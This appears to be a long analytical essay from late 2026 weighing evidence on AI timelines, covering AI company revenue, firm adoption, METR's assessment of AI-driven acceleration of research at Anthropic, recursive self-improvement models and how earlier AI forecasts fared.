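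Companies can hire less without laying anyone off. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid off a worker. Skipped hires would affect young people first, because more of them are looking for their first job. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among workers aged 22–25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Other causes, such as earlier overhiring by technology companies, might explain part of the gap. Even if AI explains all of it, AI that can do a junior employee's tasks may still be far from replacing an experienced researcher.

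### Why revenue points the other way

Revenue has grown far faster than adoption. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's annualised revenue had exceeded $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in early 2026 they were growing 80-fold on an annualised basis, as Clubic reported in *It surprised us* (2026).

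People with short timelines treat revenue as a leading indicator because customers pay for AI as they use it, whereas gains in profits and national productivity may take years to appear. Customers also have reason to judge AI carefully, since they are spending their own money. Revenue also funds the chips that AI companies need to develop better models.

The commentator Richard Hanania writes that people who consider AI a normal technology "prefer to look at market indicators", while their opponents listen to people in the industry. Revenue is a market indicator, but it favours the opponents. However, it measures what customers spend on AI rather than what they gain from it. At a company studied by He and colleagues, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.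 If other customers are similar, AI companies' revenue can grow much faster than the work their products help people complete. The tools could still be a bargain, since $856 is a small fraction of a programmer's monthly pay.

Only a quarter of American firms report using AI, and few say it has affected their profits much. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion, but it is weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because slow adoption by dentists and builders is likely under both views.

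Rapid revenue growth and slow adoption can coexist while AI revenue is small relative to the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $105 billion in mid-2026, equal to about a third of 1% of the American economy, and some of that came from abroad. If this revenue tripled every year, it would equal about 1% of the economy in mid-2027, 3% in 2028 and 9% in 2029. Within about three years, either this growth will slow sharply or AI will become a large part of the economy. The second outcome would be very hard to reconcile with diffusion over several decades.

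### What each view implies for the next few years

Neither camp has published numerical forecasts for most of these indicators. The ranges below are inferences from their arguments and from current trends, and members of either camp might choose different numbers. The short-timeline column assumes that AI automates AI research in 2027 and that nobody deliberately slows it down.

| Indicator | Latest evidence | Long-timeline view, end of 2028 | Short-timeline view, end of 2028 |
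|---|---|---|---|
| Success on repeated attempts at messy computer-based tasks, without avoidable help | One attempt, one avoidable intervention | Below 90% on most tasks | Above 99% on most tasks |
| American firms using AI | 25% | 40–50% | 45–60% |
| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | 19% | 15–30% | Over 30%, with a gap among older workers too |
| Annual growth in American labour productivity | Usually about 1.5–2% | 1.5–2.5% | 2–4%, then rising quickly |
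| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | About $105 billion | Under $500 billion | Over $1 trillion |

The ranges for adoption overlap because the number of firms using AI depends little on how good the best model is. The Census figure rose by about eight percentage points a year between November 2025 and October 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029, or by early 2029 if adoption follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. Productivity growth is also a poor early test, because an AI company could automate all its research without much immediate effect on national output.

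Reliability tests should distinguish between the views sooner, and they are fairly cheap. The app agent had spent $25 when it submitted its work to Apple. For about $1,500, evaluators could run a task of that size 59 times on a private copy of the submission system, then read the logs to see how often the agent invented a phone number.

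## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Both camps would treat a large speed-up in AI research as strong evidence for short timelines. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on one, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months. The speed-up would also begin inside AI companies, well before it affected national productivity or employment.

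Outsiders can hardly observe whether AI is speeding up AI research, so they have to rely on indirect signs. Most of the research happens inside a few companies, which treat their methods as trade secrets and have mixed incentives when they describe their own progress, since a fast pace attracts investors but also regulators. In an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made them more frequent. But even a surge of new algorithms wouldn't show how quickly a company is improving its next model.

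### From automated tasks to a feedback loop

Much of the confusion comes from treating four quantities as if they were one. Each can be large while the next is small.

| Quantity | What it tells us | Latest figure for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | How much of the work AI does | Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work (August 2026) |
| Individual uplift | How much more a researcher produces with AI | About 12 times, by staff's own estimates (October 2026) |
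| Pace of progress | How much faster the company's models improve | About twice the earlier rate (October 2026) |
| Strength of the feedback loop | Whether each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going | No direct measurement |

The first figure comes from an index that Anthropic published in September, which Reuters covered in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Claude had led under 1% of the work in February. "Leads" here means working under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. In a guest post for the newsletter Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam points out that although AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks, Anthropic's chart shows none that it completed autonomously.

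Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why automating most of a job may bring only a moderate speed-up. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08)). The other 20% then takes up most of the time.

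| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Each camp can find support in this table. A company might automate four fifths of its research and still depend on people for the part that limits its speed, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But if AI is very fast, automating the last few per cent makes an enormous difference, so a long period of modest gains could end abruptly. The law also uses shares of working time, whereas Anthropic's index counts tasks. If the 26% of tasks that Claude leads are mostly short, they could make up a much smaller share of the work.

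### How much more researchers produce

Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this implies for research. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that every standard economic model he tried gave an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. (Others at METR disagreed, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.)

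One common model assumes that researchers always split their time between coding and other work in the same proportions, and that each kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive if coding takes half their time (8^½), and twice as productive if it takes a third (8^⅓).

The result depends on code and other work being partly interchangeable. A commenter on Kwa's note considered the opposite case, in which every project needs the two in fixed proportions and coding once took half the time. Even if coding then took no time, the amount of useful code could only double. An eightfold increase would mean that the proportions aren't fixed, or that much of the new code adds little. The comments suggest the second could happen if staff test many more product ideas but find good ones about as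 often as before.

Experiments on individual programmers haven't settled whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% in early 2025, then began a larger study that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider the larger study's results unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. And it couldn't reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they were running several agents at once. These problems will probably get worse as AI becomes more useful, since fewer people will agree to work without it.

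Surveys are easier to run, but their results are less reliable. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and because gains in individual productivity aren't the same as faster progress by the company.

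Researchers' productivity can rise much more than the pace of progress. On the rough assumption that progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, its pace rises with the square root of each. If the supply of chips stays the same, doubling researchers' productivity makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. Making progress 1.7 times as fast requires a 2.9-fold increase in productivity, which is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration in progress "a much bigger deal" than a 1.7-fold increase in productivity. On the same assumption, a true 12-fold increase in productivity would make progress 3.5 times as fast, which is more than METR thinks likely. Either Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or their labour matters less than is assumed here.

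### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The best evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic invited METR while preparing to go public, and gave it more internal data than any AI company had shared before for this purpose. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

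Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. The data included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with samples of the tasks
- the history of improvements in training methods and in how efficiently Anthropic uses data and chips
- training compute, staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- lines of code, pull requests, and spending on AI agents over time
- internal surveys, forecasts and documents about research that AI had done on its own.

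METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. Some particularly sensitive topics were off limits in the interviews, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is the judgement of most of the staff who worked on the assessment rather than a calculation, and the staff disagreed among themselves. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to a factor of 1.3 or 3.

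The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the figure varies even more under other reasonable choices of method. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 a year before October 2025 (29 ÷ 1.9).

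Much of the case for acceleration depends on models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress has otherwise continued at its old rate.

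Public data for the whole industry show a much smaller change. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the trend since late 2024. Several explanations could reconcile this with METR's finding. The best models may be unreleased, or Anthropic's version of the index may favour tasks at which its models have improved most. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, which would speed up its own progress but not the frontier's. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the comparison exaggerates the change.

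METR lists other ways its assessment could be wrong. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, on which AI improves most easily, so progress on vaguer work could be slower. But some of the growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

### What Anthropic kept secret

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the missing evidence, but it acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even people who saw the redacted evidence found it hard to interpret, and METR says much of it had several plausible readings.

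Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what is driving the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". To be more useful than METR's public version, that analysis would have to include the unreleased models' scores, or at least show how the estimate changes without them.

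Independent access made a difference because Anthropic's public and private accounts didn't match. The public version of its August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The private version was less confident. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

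The difference between "just below two" and "about two" is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but it mattered because a doubling caused by AI is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic had said a day earlier that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. Anthropic's declaration therefore isn't a second measurement that confirms METR's.

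### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company can speed up without AI's help by buying more chips, hiring better researchers, finding a new source of training data or making a lucky breakthrough. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but the other explanations are harder to exclude. METR thinks they probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. A hiring spree or a single discovery could have started it, but according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasons that such causes can't explain why it has lasted so long.

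METR guesses that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI, but the number is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers rather than contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

The AI Futures Project turned METR's two estimates into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7. The simplest way to get there is to start with the historical pace of 1 and add 80% of the increase:

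1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

How much slower Anthropic would be without AI is a slightly different question. If other causes account for the remaining 20% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the historical pace, and AI raises it to 1.9 times. Growth rates often combine multiplicatively, but splitting the increase that way makes little difference.

| Way of dividing the acceleration | If the pace is 1.9 times the old one | If it is twice the old one |
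|---|---|---|
| Add 80% of the increase to the historical pace | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| Compare the actual pace with the pace without AI | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| Raise the acceleration to the power of 0.8 | 1.67 | 1.74 |

All six results are close to 1.7, so the group's arithmetic is sound. METR's inputs are much more uncertain. With the first method, an overall acceleration of 1.3 would put AI's contribution at 1.24, and an acceleration of 3 would put it at 2.6. If AI is responsible for only half of the increase rather than 80%, the estimated overall acceleration of 1.9 would put AI's contribution at 1.45.

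The commenter dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines and found another reasonable interpretation, in which Claude Mythos was a large one-off improvement and progress then continued at 1.63 times its earlier rate. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos raised the figure to 1.69. METR's data rule out a jump with no change in the trend, but they fit a jump followed by a moderate acceleration quite well. Attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, as METR does, reduces the lower figure to 1.5.

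dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic has only recently reached double its old pace and that 1.5 times would be more accurate for much of 2026. The error bars are wide enough that the pattern could even be noise that happens to match what people expected. METR quoted 11 Anthropic researchers, and dprkay counted two who brought up hiring. One thought it mattered most, and the other ranked it among the top two causes. Another researcher's favoured explanation was something other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

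METR's team had not expected a faster pace at Anthropic. They thought diminishing returns and the dependence of progress on ever more chips made a clear acceleration unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the automation of AI research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's staff changed their minds after seeing the private evidence, which is some reason to trust the conclusion, since people more often find what they already expect. But their change of mind doesn't show outsiders how strong the evidence was.

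### How one estimate led to forecasts of 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. They calculated that a 1.7-fold acceleration puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival of a SAR | What it assumes |
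|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | Automation will speed up progress further |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up again |
| Growth in software uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The uplift gained from each extra point keeps rising as it has recently |
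| Tom Davidson's simple model of takeoff | Some time in 2027 | A software-only singularity happens |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | AI keeps taking over tasks as it has recently |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 | Uplift grows exponentially |

Where the table gives two dates, the group varied one assumption. For research taste, the date depends on whether the group allows for uncertainty about the inputs. For uplift per ECI point, the group gets July if it assumes there was no meaningful automation a year ago, and December if it assumes staff have reported their uplift accurately throughout.

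The straight-line forecast for research taste seems the most informative of these, because it doesn't depend on a feedback loop. In the group's model, AI will be good enough at choosing experiments by the end of 2027 if Anthropic keeps improving at its recent pace. But that date depends on how good AI's taste is now, which nobody has measured well on open-ended research. In the simulations behind the February date, the median AI in September 2026 already had as much research taste as the median human researcher.

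Anthropic's automation index is much weaker evidence for a date. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which is how new technologies usually spread, gets there by about February 2027. An AI that leads 90% of tasks under supervision still falls well short of a SAR. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from the same data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

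The methods are also far from independent. Almost all of them use data from Anthropic, mostly from the past year, and several depend on METR's estimate or on self-reports from Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic has been catching up with competitors, or if its index exaggerates recent gains, most of the dates in the table would move later together.

The February date has a further problem. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given a 1.7-fold speed-up by November less than a 4% chance, or odds of about 1 to 24. If a real speed-up made METR's result five times as likely, the odds would rise to 5 to 24, a probability of about 17%. Someone who fully trusted the August model should therefore have concluded that METR was probably wrong.

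The group concluded instead that its model was wrong, which is reasonable, since a model with so many guessed inputs deserved less trust than METR's evidence. But to get February 2027, the group kept only the few simulations in which the speed-up had already happened and continued them. Those simulations combine unusual assumptions that produced fast growth, so they naturally keep growing fast. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted arrival moved later. The group has looked for mistakes in the model and describes that analysis as highly preliminary.

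The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down much. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay is small compared with the differences between these methods' forecasts.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can double the speed of research without causing an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to lead to further improvements that are at least as large. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a formal model of this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR, but a simple calculation shows the main idea.

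Suppose people make an improvement of one unit, and the better AI then contributes a further *k* units that would not otherwise have happened. Those lead to another *k*² units, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

With a *k* of 0.5, AI doubles the effect of people's work, but progress still depends on them. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and progress can continue without them.

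*k* rises as AI does more of the research, because human bottlenecks then waste less of each improvement. It falls as good ideas become harder to find and as experiments compete for a limited supply of chips. The short-timeline view depends on the upward effect outweighing the downward ones before they become strong.

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure works like *k*, then *k* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and progress is only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as it would be if people worked alone. METR's estimate looks inconsistent with that. If the AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 is the full effect of such a loop, then *k* is about 0.4 and would need to be only two and a half times higher to reach 1. But *k* could be higher than 0.4, because some effects of the latest models won't have appeared yet, or lower, because some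 of the acceleration might come from a one-time gain, such as researchers learning to use agents well.

Naam distinguishes five types of AI self-improvement, ranging from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway loop. He thinks the first two already exist, because AI helps researchers and powerful models help train smaller ones. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without people, but with diminishing returns, so he thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough. Amodei also says that AI can't yet build its own successor, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him as adding that "it may be capable of it in the near future".

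Part of Naam's case comes from data that OpenAI published about its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. He estimates that their 80% time horizon on such work was about 15 minutes, and that July's figure was no higher than the average for January through July 2026. He also estimates from the ECI score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that its horizon on METR's tasks would be about four hours, or 16 times as long. *AI 2027* had predicted about 11 hours, or 44 times the 15-minute estimate.

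This is good evidence against the idea that AI will soon run a research programme alone. It is weaker evidence against a speed-up, because an AI that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time. If the gap between benchmarks and research stayed the same size, it would only push back the forecast dates, but Naam's finding that the horizon barely grew suggests that the gap may be widening. However, researchers give AI harder tasks as it improves, and they may also describe those tasks less carefully, so a flat success rate needn't mean that the models have stopped getting better.

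The cost of running AI agents could also limit the loop. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that a researcher there at the 90th percentile of usage used $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Another five doublings at that rate would bring it to $240,000 a day by about mid-February 2027. OpenAI's real costs may be only a tenth of its prices, but growth this fast still can't last long. If part of today's acceleration comes from running more agents rather than better ones, that part will level off unless agents become much cheaper. METR had data on Anthropic's spending on agents and its computing power for experiments, and found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

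Checkable benchmarks mostly leave out the part of research that AI does worst. Kirgis and colleagues tested that part in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when a machine answers their question differently. Still, the agents failed as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. If AI mostly speeds up parts of research that weren't the bottleneck, it can write far more code while the number of worthwhile findings barely changes.

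The AI Futures Project can reply that Anthropic's pace seems to have doubled even though AI still has these weaknesses. On this view, AI assistance can shorten the wait for the next model without matching the best researchers' judgement, and that model may have better judgement. METR's assessment supports the first claim. The best evidence so far for the second is the preliminary result that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers, which are the easiest kind.

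Repeating METR's assessment in mid-2027 would be a good test of the loop, because Anthropic's researchers should have much better models by then. If *k* is stuck at about 0.4, better models won't raise the pace any further, and the speed-up will remain about 1.7-fold. If AI has taken over enough of the remaining work to raise *k* to 0.7, the speed-up will be more than threefold. The AI Futures Project should expect *k* to be close to 0.7, and would have to explain why if it were still about 0.4.

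## How earlier forecasts and bets turned out

Many older forecasts about AI can now be checked. Most underestimated test scores and revenue, while forecasts of little change in economic growth and employment were right. The record shows some habits that forecasters can correct for. It is weaker evidence about which view of AI timelines is right, because people with short and long timelines were about equally accurate in a survey that compared them.

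### What forecasters expected of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which he had joined in August 2025. The panel has 60 superforecasters and, according to Murphy and colleagues, 339 experts. The superforecasters either finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament or were certified by a company called Good Judgment, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

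The table also includes two other groups. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts that 169 experts and superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament.

| Question | Who answered | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
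| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
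| Share of American work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | Panel experts | 4% | 5.7% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters and experts, in 2022 | 2.3% and 8.6% probability | Achieved in July 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024 | About 2054 | Claimed by OpenAI in September 2026, awaiting validation |

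The outcomes are Todd's figures, except in the AI Digest and Olympiad rows. Other evidence supports some of them. Naam's estimate of a four-hour 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April, fits the time-horizon row. Press reports of the two companies' revenue add up to about $105 billion by August. The figures for work hours and for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems, depend on Todd's account.

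Todd's forecasts were higher than most. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was well above those of the average expert, superforecaster and member of the public, and AI still passed it a year early. The panel's forecasts varied widely, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

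The forecast that AI would assist with 4% of US work hours in 2025 was closer, but it implied very little growth, since generative AI already accounted for up to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024. The experts expected the share to reach 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* reproduces the panel's question, which relies on a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study or a similar source.

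### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames his errors partly on not knowing in early 2025, when nobody knew, whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged what a few points on a benchmark mean. If AI improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first gain and expects another two points from 10% will forecast 12% instead of 20%.

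Simple extrapolation might have done better. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that continued the current trend. They also failed to beat one that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it showed no sign of beating the trend algorithm either.

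The AI Digest respondents did better on benchmarks. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, but too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and a test of simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). Their one overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted 88% and the best model scored 80.9%. OpenAI's later audit suggests that faulty questions could have held scores down, though Epoch AI had doubted this, so the error may be due more to flaws in the benchmark than to poor forecasting.

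Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But if they had started from $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, their forecast of $19.2 billion would still have been too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Todd finds that AI experts did somewhat better than superforecasters and the public. In the 2022 tournament, experts also did better than superforecasters on four questions about AI, covering the Olympiad and three benchmarks. Experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Treating each group as one forecaster and multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives a ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in AI, so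 together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single result with a ratio of between 2 and 4.

The experts also lost their advantage outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

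The researchers' forecast of 2054 for solving a famous open problem looks like the worst miss. OpenAI claims to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, 28 years earlier, though Todd says formal validation could take several years. Todd had put only a 7% chance on such a result by the end of 2027. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis may also count, depending on how much of the work AI must do on its own. The panel's experts had answered an easier question, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

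### Forecasts that were right or came too early

Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says there have been none. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". These forecasts deserve credit, since dramatic predictions get more attention. But assuming no change would have worked just as well, and *AI 2027* also predicted that the economy would look fairly normal at this stage.

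Some AI company leaders were too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on LessWrong, rates as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The review also covers people who weren't company executives, including Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. He was wrong, but if OpenAI's proof holds up, he was off by only nine months, compared with 28 years for the surveyed researchers. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

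Todd suggests that anyone who assumed company leaders' six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. If delays grow in proportion, an event a leader expects in five years could take up to 15. Adjusting leaders' forecasts this way is therefore much more useful for predicting next year's models than for deciding between the two views of timelines.

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can be checked within months. Redwood Research gave it about a 6% chance, and wished Anthropic had also predicted earlier stages so that outsiders could have checked sooner whether the forecast was on track.

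### How *AI 2027* graded itself

The *AI 2027* scenario did include such earlier stages. At the start of 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario, and the overall figure was about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including useful but unreliable agents. One exception was the leading company's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months but which seemed to be two months at most.

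| Measure | *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | A rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The time horizon has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was slightly ahead of the curve that the group's model should have produced, but well behind the published curve.

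Stretching the scenario's calendar can turn the overall grade into a forecast. The scenario was published in April 2025, and its takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would start after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

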